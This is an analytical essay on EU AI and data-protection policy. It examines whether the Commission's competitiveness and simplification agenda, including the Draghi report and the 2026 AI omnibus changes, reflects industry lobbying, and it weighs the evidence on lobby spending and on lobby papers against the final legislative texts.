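# "Competitiveness" and "simplification" in the EU debate on AI rules: the claim that they repackage industry lobbying

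## The Draghi report, the AI Act and the digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed rewriting a large part of the EU's digital law, including the 2024 AI Act. The Commission calls this simplification and says it is cutting the cost and overlap of rules so that European firms can compete. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, says the Commission is carrying out a corporate lobbying programme under that name.

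The official aim, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026), is to simplify rules to support long-term competitiveness while still protecting economic, social and environmental goals. (The Council represents national governments and passes EU laws together with the European Parliament.) Critics call the programme deregulation because, they say, several of the changes remove or weaken legal duties. Both descriptions can be true of the same package, since one bill can both merge two reporting forms and remove a safeguard.

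Corporate Europe Observatory has worked since 1997. Its donor appeal, *I have a request*, lists big tech among its subjects, along with farming, energy and finance. According to its *Who we are*, it refuses money from companies and EU institutions and is funded by individual donations and grants from trusts and foundations. Corporate Europe Observatory (2020) reported that Transparify, which rates how openly organisations disclose their funding, gave it the top mark of five stars. It often works with LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for lobby transparency. Together they run the website LobbyFacts, where they ask readers to donate to both and describe their purpose as exposing corporate lobbying.

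Both groups campaign against the changes to the digital rules as well as researching them, so neither is a neutral observer. This affects what they look for and how they describe what they find, but it is no reason to discount the documents they have obtained or the meetings they have counted, which anyone can check.

### What Draghi recommended

The Commission rests much of its case on a report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asked him for it in 2023, and he consulted companies and trade associations, among others, while writing it. He delivered it on 9 September 2024. It has some 400 pages and about 170 recommendations, according to Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi calls for greater focus on competitiveness objectives in EU budget*.

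"Competitiveness" has no settled meaning. Draghi (2024), in *The future of European competitiveness*, ties it to productivity growth, which he regards as the main source of rising living standards. He rejects treating it as a contest for export shares and warns against protecting "national champions" or holding down wages. He does accept help for particular industries whose foreign rivals enjoy lighter regulation or large subsidies. To show that a rule harms competitiveness in this sense, one has to show that it slows productivity growth or puts an otherwise productive firm at a disadvantage; showing that it costs a company money is not enough.

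Draghi's diagnosis is mostly about technology. EU labour productivity rose to 95% of the American level by 1995 but has since fallen below 80%. Excluding the tech sector, he writes, productivity growth over the past twenty years has been roughly equal in the EU and the US. American developers have produced around 70% of foundational AI models since 2017. Three American companies hold more than 65% of the European cloud market, while the largest European operator holds 2%. According to figures relayed by the Italian news agency ANSA (2024), American firms receive 61% of global funding for AI start-ups and EU firms 6%.

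Most of Draghi's remedies have little to do with repealing rules. He wants the EU to raise investment by around 5 percentage points of GDP a year, partly through joint European funding, and compares this with the Marshall Plan, which added 1–2% a year in the countries that received it. He wants governments to complete the single market, whose remaining barriers cost around 10% of potential GDP on one estimate he cites, and to integrate capital markets so that household savings reach growing companies. For AI, LexisNexis' *Draghi report urges EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2024) highlights his proposals for a new law to promote cloud computing and AI, more computing capacity, and "sandboxes", in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. The law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*, notes that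 he also asks for enough staff and money to enforce the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the conduct of the largest platforms. That request makes it hard to describe the whole report as a wish list of Big Tech (here Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft).

Regulation is nevertheless one of Draghi's themes. He cites a survey in which more than 60% of EU companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment. Collison's *Draghi on Europe* reproduces a passage in which Draghi counts around 100 tech-focused laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and objects that many of the laws prescribe business practices in advance to avert risks that may never arise. His example from the AI Act is the extra duties on general-purpose models (those usable for many different tasks) once the computing power behind them passes a fixed threshold.

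Draghi is milder about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, than the later debate might suggest. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he praises the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act but fears that their complexity and overlaps will hold back AI in European industry. He recommends simplified rules, "harmonised implementation of the GDPR" across member states and an end to overlaps with the AI Act, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ANSA still reported that his sharpest criticism was of these two laws. These recommendations do not include postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. Draghi called for that a year later, in a speech in September 2025.

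### The parts of the AI Act in dispute

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. These duties are stricter for riskier uses. The Act bans a few practices and imposes light duties or none on most everyday software. The argument over simplification is largely about the high-risk systems in between.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it serves a purpose in a sensitive area listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit, education or policing. The provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity.

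A provider whose system falls in one of the listed areas can avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts job applications into folders by vacancy might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not. The provider needs no authority's approval beforehand. It must document its assessment before the system goes on sale and, under the Act, enter the system in a public EU database. Registration is a small burden compared with the duties the provider avoids, but without it journalists, researchers and the people the system affects would have no ready way to learn that a company had exempted itself.

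The Act sets its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies translate them into technical specifications called harmonised standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. It may prove compliance another way, but that is slower and less certain. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed areas and a year later for products, but the standards were not ready.

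### From political guidelines to legislation

The main steps, with those of the AI legislation as Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital laws, records them, run as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Von der Leyen presents her political guidelines for 2024–2029, which promise a more competitive economy and less administrative burden |
| 9 September 2024 | Draghi delivers his report |
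| July 2025 | The Commission refuses calls for a general pause in the AI Act |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the digital omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional deal on the AI omnibus |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the AI omnibus; the Council follows on 29 June |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI omnibus enters into force |
| 21 October 2026 | The Council agrees its position on the data omnibus |

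The guidelines came out two months before the report, so the Commission had chosen its approach to administrative burden before the public could read Draghi's argument. Von der Leyen has said, however, that his work informed her.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the high-risk rules was in tension with its refusal that July to pause the Act. It was not strictly a reversal, because the omnibus left the Act's existing bans and its duties on general-purpose models in force, but the delay was a large part of what the companies asking for a pause had wanted.

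An omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once. The digital omnibus came in two parts. The AI omnibus amends the AI Act, and the data omnibus amends the GDPR and other rules on data, privacy and the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) found that industry generally welcomed some measures as operational streamlining, while stakeholders saw others as more substantive changes to existing safeguards. They placed the GDPR amendments at the centre of the argument over simplification and deregulation. The AI omnibus moved faster than the data omnibus because the AI Act's high-risk duties would otherwise have begun in August 2026, and it took effect six days before they were due.

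### What the adopted AI omnibus changed

The new dates are the largest change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the high-risk duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in the listed areas, and by twelve months, to 2 August 2028, for systems in regulated products. The legislators attribute the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards and guidance were ready. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė warned that this could complicate planning if companies could not predict when the duties would start. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead.

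The delay has lasting effects because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. The omnibus extends that exemption to further units of the same type and model. A hiring or credit tool that reaches the market before December 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

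Smaller firms get lighter procedures. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also "small mid-caps" (larger companies with fewer than 750 employees), may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Small mid-caps also gain the lower ceiling on fines. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may now use a simplified quality management system, previously open only to the very smallest companies. Big Tech gets none of this relief on paperwork or fines, though companies of every size benefit from the later dates.

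The Commission had proposed to abolish the registration duty for providers that judge their own systems not to be high-risk, but the legislators kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They shortened the entry, so providers no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds for that judgment or the countries in which they offer the system. Outsiders can still see that a company has claimed the exemption and under which legal conditions, but not its reasoning. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

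The duty to train staff changed in a similar way. The Commission wanted to replace companies' obligation to ensure "AI literacy" with encouragement from public authorities. The adopted text still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The rules for machinery, by contrast, were relaxed more than the Commission had proposed. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

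Other provisions of the omnibus add duties or strengthen enforcement. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A user breaks it by using a system to make such material. The Commission's proposal did not include this ban. The omnibus also gives the AI Office, a department of the Commission, sole charge of enforcing the Act against AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and against most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises and impose fines. Big Tech companies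 may find one central supervisor simpler to deal with than 27 national ones, but it is not clear that the office will be more lenient.

### The data omnibus in late 2026

The data omnibus has no comparable deadline and has moved slowly. The Commission proposed to make the definition of personal data depend on whether the company holding the data could identify the person, which critics said would take much pseudonymous data out of the GDPR's reach. National governments rejected this change. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position they agreed on 21 October keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the position as simplification. It would also make it easier to train AI on personal data, and for that reason Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*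 (2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes it as a weakening of data protection.

Parliament was further from a common view, with its political camps still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). In mid-November, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) still described the GDPR changes as plans. As of December 2026, the AI omnibus is law, but the data omnibus remains a proposal on which Parliament and Council have yet to agree.

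## Business influence on the Draghi report and on Brussels

Corporate Europe Observatory's case against the digital omnibus starts with "competitiveness", the word the Commission uses to justify it, and goes back several years before the proposal. *'Competitiveness'* (September 2024) argued that business groups had campaigned since 2022 to make competitiveness the EU's first priority, and that the Commission's programme for the next five years repeated their demands.

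### A word without an agreed meaning

The Observatory objects that nobody agrees on what competitiveness is. BusinessEurope, the EU-wide employers' federation, complains that high taxes damage it, but the Nordic countries have high taxes and rank high for competitiveness. BusinessEurope also treats Europe's slower growth as a sign that Europe is less competitive than the United States, although a strong American economy is not in itself a problem for Europe. The Observatory concludes that the word serves mainly to make politicians act as big business wants. In 1996, the Dutch academic Bastiaan van Apeldoorn asked a senior official of the European Round Table for Industry, a club of chief executives from about 60 of Europe's largest companies, what the term meant. The official, whom the Observatory quotes, called it a useful word, but one like "a paper bag into which you put things".

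The remark came from one anonymous official, 28 years before the Draghi report. It is good evidence that a leading lobby group valued the term for its vagueness, but Draghi defines it in terms of productivity growth. Some critics accept that he does, including three Austrian researchers who ask in Social Europe's *Draghi on 'competitiveness'* (2024) why he did not simply call his programme a productivity and growth agenda. They cite the economist Paul Krugman's 1994 argument that countries do not compete as companies do, and that politicians use the word when they need support for unpopular policies.

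The Observatory has a better argument, which does not depend on the definition, that what helps a company may harm the economy around it. Stronger patents help pharmaceutical companies but make medicines more expensive. European carmakers fought off strict fuel-consumption standards for two decades and, in the Observatory's view, were less ready for electric competitors as a result. One can doubt this account of the car industry and still accept the distinction between what benefits a company and what benefits the economy, which Draghi's own definition also requires.

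### The campaigns of 2022 to 2024

The Round Table and BusinessEurope issued a joint statement with three other business coalitions in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Observatory regards the statement as the start of an intensified push for cheaper energy, lighter regulation and a completed single market. Each of the two groups then ran its own campaign. In its campaign, Reboot Europe, BusinessEurope argued that the EU had spent one term on crises and on "regulating the green and digital transitions" and should use the next to improve competitiveness.

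The demand that most resembles the later legislation came from heavy industry. In February 2024 a coalition led by Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, presented the Antwerp Declaration to von der Leyen at a meeting with up to 60 industry leaders at the chemical company BASF's premises. Its first demand was that the Commission open the new term with an "omnibus" bill to correct all the relevant EU rules already in force. In April the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, said he would propose an omnibus directive to simplify, streamline or abolish European standards. Von der Leyen's guidelines of July 2024 promised to "stress-test the entire EU acquis" (the whole body of EU law) and to simplify it "while maintaining high standards". Cefic's director general said the signatories had been "heard loud and clear".

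That last remark proves little, because lobbyists have an interest in telling their members that they succeeded. The sequence of events is stronger evidence, since industry put a specific demand to von der Leyen in person and five months later she promised something close to it. But the signatories made chemicals, steel, paper and cement, and they objected mostly to climate and environmental rules. The Observatory's article gives much stronger evidence of pressure to reopen EU law in general than of pressure to reopen the AI Act. In its closest digital example, the article notes that the Round Table and BusinessEurope wanted a "free flow of data" and that the guidelines promised a simpler legal framework for sharing data.

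The idea was not new in 2022 either. The Round Table had proposed a similar screening of all EU rules in 2012, but backed away from it when journalists asked about it. The researchers writing for Social Europe count two decades of Commission programmes for lighter regulation. In *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*, Kaltheuner, Saari and colleagues trace the fear of falling behind in technology to the 1970s and 1980s, when the rivals were Japan and the United States. The idea did not originate with the campaigns, but they may explain why the Commission took it up when it did.

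All these steps came before Draghi delivered his report, so it cannot have caused the business campaigns. Its publication cannot have caused the guidelines either, although the Commission's page on *The future of European competitiveness* presents many of the recommendations as "reflected" in them. His work may still have influenced the guidelines, because he had previewed his analysis in a speech in April 2024. In the text reproduced by Money.it, he complained that energy-intensive industries in other regions face "a lower regulatory burden". For simplification in general, though, the report looks more like a justification for a course already chosen than its cause. Such a justification can still matter a great deal, because a former central bank president can win over governments that would discount the same request from a trade association.

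Digital rules, by contrast, became prominent on the simplification agenda after Draghi criticised the GDPR and the AI Act, according to LobbyControl and the Observatory themselves in their joint publication, *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). On that account, his report did help to cause what followed, so it matters who influenced him.

### Whom Draghi heard

In May 2024, before Draghi's report was published, thirteen organisations, including Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, signed The Good Lobby's *Open letter to Mario Draghi and Ursula von der Leyen* (2024). They objected that Draghi was meeting the European Round Table for Industry and BusinessEurope while many civil society groups had not been given a hearing, and asked him to disclose all his meetings with interest groups. He did not answer, according to the Observatory's *Between the lines* (2024).

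That press release followed the publication of the list of contributors on 18 September 2024. The Observatory and LobbyControl counted 236 contributions, made in writing or in meetings. Companies, trade associations and consultancies supplied 157 of them. The groups give this share as 65%, but it is 66.5%. NGOs, trade unions, and consumer and patient organisations supplied 12, or 5%. Most of the rest came from academics, think tanks and public bodies.

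The report's acknowledgements (German edition: European Commission, *Die Zukunft der europäischen Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*, 2024) list the organisations consulted. They include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Apple. Among the European technology companies are the AI developer Mistral AI, the software maker SAP, the cloud provider OVHcloud, Spotify, Ericsson, Nokia and the chip-equipment maker ASML. All eight NGOs on the list are environmental or climate groups. There is one consumer organisation and no digital-rights group, so on the AI Act and the GDPR the consultation was even more lopsided than the 5% suggests. One of the eight NGOs, the European Environmental Bureau, denied having taken part. It told Soler (2024), in *Critics slam Mario Draghi's landmark EU competitiveness report as 'one-sided'*, that it had asked to meet Draghi's team without success.

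Responding to the criticism, a Commission spokesperson said that Draghi was an independent adviser and that "it was up to him to choose his working methods". Draghi's office did not respond to Soler. A better defence is that anyone studying why companies fail to invest and grow will mostly have to ask companies, so a competent inquiry would probably get most of its contributions from business. This does not explain the absence of digital-rights groups, because Draghi also assessed the GDPR and the AI Act, which exist largely to protect individuals.

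The count also gives a short letter the same weight as a long collaboration. Draghi credits the analysis and recommendations largely to sixteen named people, most of them academic economists, including Philippe Aghion, Jean Tirole and Fiona Scott Morton. The 157 corporate contributors did not want the same things either. OVHcloud competes with Amazon and Microsoft, and the list includes wind and solar associations as well as oil companies. But some think tanks outside the corporate count have corporate backers. Draghi heard from one such think tank, CERRE, which works on regulation in Brussels. *Charting a European path to competitiveness*, a later CERRE study (Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli, 2026), acknowledges support or input from Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, alongside two national telecoms regulators, and states that these members bear no responsibility for its contents.

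Olivier Hoedeman of the Observatory said that large parts of the report "read like a corporate wishlist". That description fits Draghi's proposals to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25%, and by 50% for small and medium-sized ones, and to include "industrial operators" in the competitiveness test that new laws must pass. It fits other parts of the report poorly. The Round Table's campaign had warned in March 2024 against an "interventionist industrial policy", but *Deconstructing Draghi* (2025), published by the European centre-left think tank FEPS, interprets the report as mainly an argument for industrial policy. The Centre for European Reform (2024), which defends Draghi, sees his main contribution as a coherent growth agenda that tries to acknowledge its trade-offs and centres on an investment gap of around €800 billion a year.

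Business leaders welcomed the report, and within days Vanham and Abrams (2024) described their support in *CEOs line up behind Mario Draghi's plan to improve Europe's competitiveness*. Ericsson makes the business case in *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, a joint appeal with Airbus, ASML, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The companies call Europe's decline "a crisis largely of our own making" and a threat to social cohesion as well as prosperity. SAP and other companies cite Draghi in support of their demands in *A CEO call for Europe's competitiveness and security*, a letter from DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's main EU association. All seven companies behind the joint appeal are on Draghi's list of contributors, so their agreement with him is hardly independent confirmation. They may still be right, because a company that has to apply a badly drafted rule is often the first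 to notice its flaws.

### Money, staff and meetings

The Observatory and LobbyControl also measure lobbying directly, using the annual budgets that organisations lobbying the EU institutions declare in the EU Transparency Register. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high* (Stieffatre, 2025) and *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) report on their October 2025 study of the digital industry, which covered 733 registered organisations according to TechCentral.ie (2025). Their June 2026 study covers all industries, but only lobbyists that declare at least €1 million each. *Innovation or irrelevance*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, gives a separate total for the five Big Tech companies.

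| Who is counted | Figures from | Declared annual spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole digital industry | 2021 | €97 million | Stieffatre |
| Whole digital industry | 2023 | €113 million | Stieffatre |
| Whole digital industry | 2025 | €151 million | Stieffatre |
| Ten largest technology spenders | 2025 | €49 million | Kroet |
| Five Big Tech companies | 2025 | over €35 million | SOMO |
| 23 technology companies and associations declaring €1 million or more | June 2026 | €73 million | LobbyControl |
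| 173 companies and associations in all industries declaring €1 million or more | June 2026 | €381.75 million | LobbyControl |

The 2026 figure of €73 million leaves out hundreds of smaller organisations, so it does not show a fall from €151 million. The technology companies and associations that each declare more than €1 million report 57.8% more spending than in 2020. Meta declares €10 million or more, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. Big Tech accounted for roughly a quarter of the industry's total in 2025, so headlines that attribute the whole €151 million to it are wrong.

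Lobbyists declare their budgets in bands, and the researchers use the lower end of each. According to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a news article on the 2025 study, the only exception is the band below €10,000, for which they used €5,000. LobbyControl and the Observatory believe that the resulting totals are too low, since the register cannot fine anyone for a false entry. But some entries are too high. After the groups complained about suspect entries in 2025, the register's staff oversaw €2.45 million of additions and some €45 million of reductions and deletions. For the 2026 study, the groups removed 16 implausibly large entries, mostly from little-known organisations. The figures for well-known companies are probably more reliable than the grand totals.

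Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the tech industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023. Of these, 437 held access badges for the European Parliament, which has 720 members. Big Tech alone had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). AI was the most frequent subject of lobbying in those months, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), which cites the same study. Across all industries, companies and business associations had 69% of the meetings with commissioners' private offices in 2025. NGOs had 16%, down from 22% under von der Leyen's first Commission.

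This evidence measures companies' access to policymakers, not their effect on policy. The EU's agenda may also have prompted some of the lobbying, since companies lobby hardest when the laws that bind them are open to change. LobbyControl and the Observatory acknowledge this when they call corporate access "both a cause, and a reflection, of the EU's agenda".

The imbalance also predates the change it is supposed to explain. Kergueno (2018), in *It's always sunny in Silicon Valley*, analysed 4,342 lobby meetings in the Commission's two digital portfolios for Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group. Meetings in these portfolios were more heavily weighted towards corporate lobbyists than those in any other. Yet in the following years the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act (on platforms' responsibility for content) and the AI Act. The Observatory itself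 says that business lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR and failed, mainly because Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance coincided with the negotiations.

If companies had privileged access both when the EU was passing strict digital laws and when it began to loosen them, something other than access must have changed. The two groups suggest several possible causes, including a right-wing majority in the Parliament, pressure from the Trump administration and the Draghi report itself. Higher spending may have helped companies take advantage of these changes, but we cannot tell how much from the budgets alone.

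### The "innovation or irrelevance" narrative

SOMO describes how Big Tech could influence policy without any decisive meeting. It argues that the companies have spent years spreading the story that innovation brings growth and competitiveness, while regulation brings stagnation and geopolitical irrelevance. They tell this story themselves and fund trade associations, think tanks and consultancies that repeat it, so that policymakers hear the same message from what look like many independent sources. A leaked Google memo on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act set out a plan to "reset the political narrative" with academic, think-tank and transatlantic allies.

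SOMO's most damaging example is the Connected Commerce Council (3C), which sent voting recommendations to members of Parliament on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the signatories, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the group, and Google funded its EU work. In a similar case involving AI, LobbyControl and the Observatory report that Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European business less than two weeks after the Draghi report. By their count, at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it.

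The organisations that answered SOMO rejected the idea that their funding shapes their opinions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank funded in part by Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, called the idea "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it would have reached the same conclusions without that support. Allied for Startups denied that its sponsors influence its positions and said it relies on Big Tech money because start-ups everywhere depend on American funding. ACT, an association of app developers that gets most of its money from Apple, called any suggestion of sponsor control "false and misleading" and dismissed a Bloomberg article in which former employees described such control. The Connected Commerce Council pointed out that it discloses its partnership with Google. Oxera, a consultancy that wrote reports on the Digital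 Markets Act for Amazon, said its conclusions were its own assessment and did not count as lobbying.

SOMO argues that companies fund people who mostly agree with them already, and that the money gets those people heard more than their opponents. This can be true even if all of these organisations are sincere, so the two sides can both be right about ITIF. ITIF's *Europe's Competitiveness Crisis Requires More Than Technocratic Tinkering* (2026) mocks a growth policy that amounts to prosecuting American technology companies "just a bit less". The criticism reads as sincere, but it also expresses a view that ITIF's funders have reason to pay for.

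It is harder to say how far the narrative changes laws. SOMO says it led legislators to give up a full ban on advertising based on tracking people online, and to add exceptions that Apple had lobbied for to the Digital Markets Act's duty to open up app stores. But both laws passed despite the companies' opposition, and SOMO still calls them a massive step forward for regulation in the public interest.

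## Lobby papers compared with the digital omnibus

Budgets and meetings show that companies had the means to influence the digital omnibus. The Observatory and LobbyControl also looked for signs of influence in the text itself. In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (January 2026), they set eight of the Commission's proposed changes beside similar requests quoted from lobby papers. They attribute seven to Big Tech and its associations, and the eighth, looser rules on automated decisions, mainly to insurers, though they expect Big Tech to benefit from it too.

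Most of the quotations come from submissions to the Commission's public call for evidence, which ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025. A few come from papers that companies sent to national governments. The groups link to the documents and usually print the proposed legal wording, so readers can check the comparison.

Five of the changes concern data protection and privacy, and belong to the data omnibus. The definition of personal data would narrow to exclude some pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Companies could refuse more requests from people for copies of their own data. AI developers could train models on personal data under "legitimate interest", a legal ground in the GDPR that does not require consent. Companies could let software alone make a decision needed for a contract, such as whether to grant a loan, even where a human could have made it. Part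 of the cookie consent rule would move from the ePrivacy Directive, an older law on electronic communications, to the GDPR and gain more exceptions.

Some of these matches are close. Google and Microsoft had both suggested moving the cookie rule into the GDPR, and Google, like the Commission, wanted to let websites measure their own audiences without asking for consent. The match with the insurers is looser. Their association, Insurance Europe, wanted to replace the advance ban on automated decisions with a right that people can invoke, whereas the Commission kept a list of permitted cases but widened it.

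### The three changes to the AI Act

The AI Act changes allow a fuller test because Parliament and the Council have adopted a final text. The table compares the demands, as the two groups quote them, with the European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A match is close if the Commission proposed substantially what the lobby paper asked for, partial if it granted only some of it or attached different conditions, and loose if the demand and the proposal have little in common beyond the general direction of the change.

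| Subject | What lobbyists asked for | What the Commission proposed | What became law | Match between demand and proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of systems that providers judge not high-risk | Dot Europe: no registration if the provider gives concrete justifications. DigitalEurope: no mandatory registration of any AI system, and no databases | No registration; providers still document their assessment and show it to authorities on request | Registration stays, with a shorter entry | Dot Europe: close. DigitalEurope: partial |
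| Start of the high-risk duties | CCIA: delay the Act until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards are available. DigitalEurope: delay the high-risk duties until at least 12 months after harmonised standards. Meta: pause the Act | Start 6 months (listed areas) or 12 months (products) after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are available, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Fixed start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | CCIA and DigitalEurope: partial. Meta: loose |
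| Sensitive data to correct bias | Google and ITI: extend the exception for high-risk systems to all AI systems and general-purpose models | Extend it to all AI systems and models where "necessary and proportionate", with safeguards | The same extension, but only where "strictly necessary" and only for biases likely to cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination | Google and ITI: close |

The Commission's proposal on registration was almost exactly what Dot Europe, an association with Big Tech members, had requested. The two groups argue that the change would "remove any possibility of public oversight" of a provider's decision to exempt itself. That is overstated, because national authorities could still have demanded the assessment. But the worry was reasonable, since an authority cannot ask for a document about a system it doesn't know exists. DigitalEurope had wanted much more, but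 the Commission kept the registration of high-risk systems. The legislators rejected even the smaller change that Dot Europe had requested.

It is harder to judge how closely the delay matches the lobby papers, and the two groups quote none of the proposed text on it. They describe a postponement of almost a year and a half, the longest the Commission's proposal allowed for the listed areas. The Commission adopted the idea, shared by DigitalEurope and CCIA (the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta), that the duties should wait for standards or similar support. But it halved the waiting time for the listed areas and set final dates. Meta's request to pause the whole Act went largely unmet, since the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. Parliament and Council then dropped the link to standards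 and made the Commission's final dates the fixed ones, so companies got the longest delay the proposal allowed, even if the standards are ready sooner.

The sensitive-data change concerns information such as ethnicity, health or political opinions. A developer who wants to find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority may need to know which applicants belong to that minority. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect bias in exceptional cases. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) asked to extend this permission to all AI systems, and the Commission proposed doing so.

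The match is real, but the two groups quote the wrong paragraph to prove it. They print the first paragraph of the new Article 4a, which covers only high-risk systems and so largely repeats the existing exception. The second paragraph extends it. They also end the quotation before the requirement for "appropriate safeguards" and omit the conditions that follow, such as deleting the data once the bias is corrected and not passing it to others. They warn of "intrusive gathering" of sensitive data to train AI, but the proposal allowed such data to be used only to detect and correct bias.

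They had better grounds to complain about a smaller change, the Commission's weakening of the test from strict necessity to necessity, but the legislators reversed it. The legislators justified the wider exception with the example of software that scores applications for public permits, where bias can shut some groups out of public services. The Observatory and LobbyControl reply that statistical correction often fails to remove discrimination and gives companies a pretext to collect more data. Even if they are right, the wider exception differs from the other two changes because the people whom AI systems might discriminate against have an interest in it, as well as the companies.

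### What a match can prove

Two texts can agree because one influenced the other, or because both respond to the same problem. The Commission justified the delay by the lack of standards and national authorities, and a company facing the August 2026 deadline would have noticed the same gap. Waiting for the standards is also an obvious remedy that officials could have thought of themselves. The match on registration is stronger evidence of influence, because Dot Europe asked for a narrow exemption from one paragraph of a long law and the Commission proposed it with much the same condition. Even so, the Commission could have found this provision on its own while looking for paperwork to cut.

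The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence, after 718 to three related consultations that spring, and this volume makes matches easier to find. Trade associations tend to send long lists of requests, so almost any relaxation of the rules would match something on one of them. The proposal came five weeks after the call closed, which suggests that officials had already drafted much of it. Industry may have influenced the draft earlier, through the spring consultations or in meetings, but the September and October submissions alone are not enough to establish that.

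Companies outside Big Tech also asked for a delay. On 3 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, the heads of nearly 50 major European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness in AI. IAPP names Airbus and Mistral AI among the signatories, who said they did not want "delay for delay's sake". IAPP also reports that Poland had suggested a pause in June and that the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years.

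The letter weakens the claim that Big Tech shaped the delay, because some European competitors of the American companies had publicly asked for it. It strengthens the broader claim that industry shaped the delay, since European manufacturers also lobby and the Commission moved towards their position within five months of ruling out a pause.

The two groups do not count the demands that the Commission refused, although several appear in their own quotations. Meta did not get its pause, and DigitalEurope did not get rid of the databases. The signatories of the July letter wanted a two-year delay and relief for general-purpose models, but the Commission offered at most sixteen months, and only for high-risk systems. *European Commission accused of ‘massive rollback’ of digital protections* (Rankin, 2025) reported that CCIA insisted simplification "cannot stop here" when the package came out.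 In July 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry still found change too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The specific refusals are better evidence than these complaints that the Commission chose among the demands, since lobbyists have every reason to keep asking for more. A stronger study would list everything that companies and civil society groups asked for and compare how much each side obtained.

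### The right of access

The method is weakest on people's right to obtain a copy of their data. Under the GDPR, a company can already refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission proposed adding requests by people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. In a paper of 16 August 2025, Google had asked the German government to support a different addition to the same sentence, covering requests that require "a disproportionate effort" given the scale of the processing and the cost of answering.

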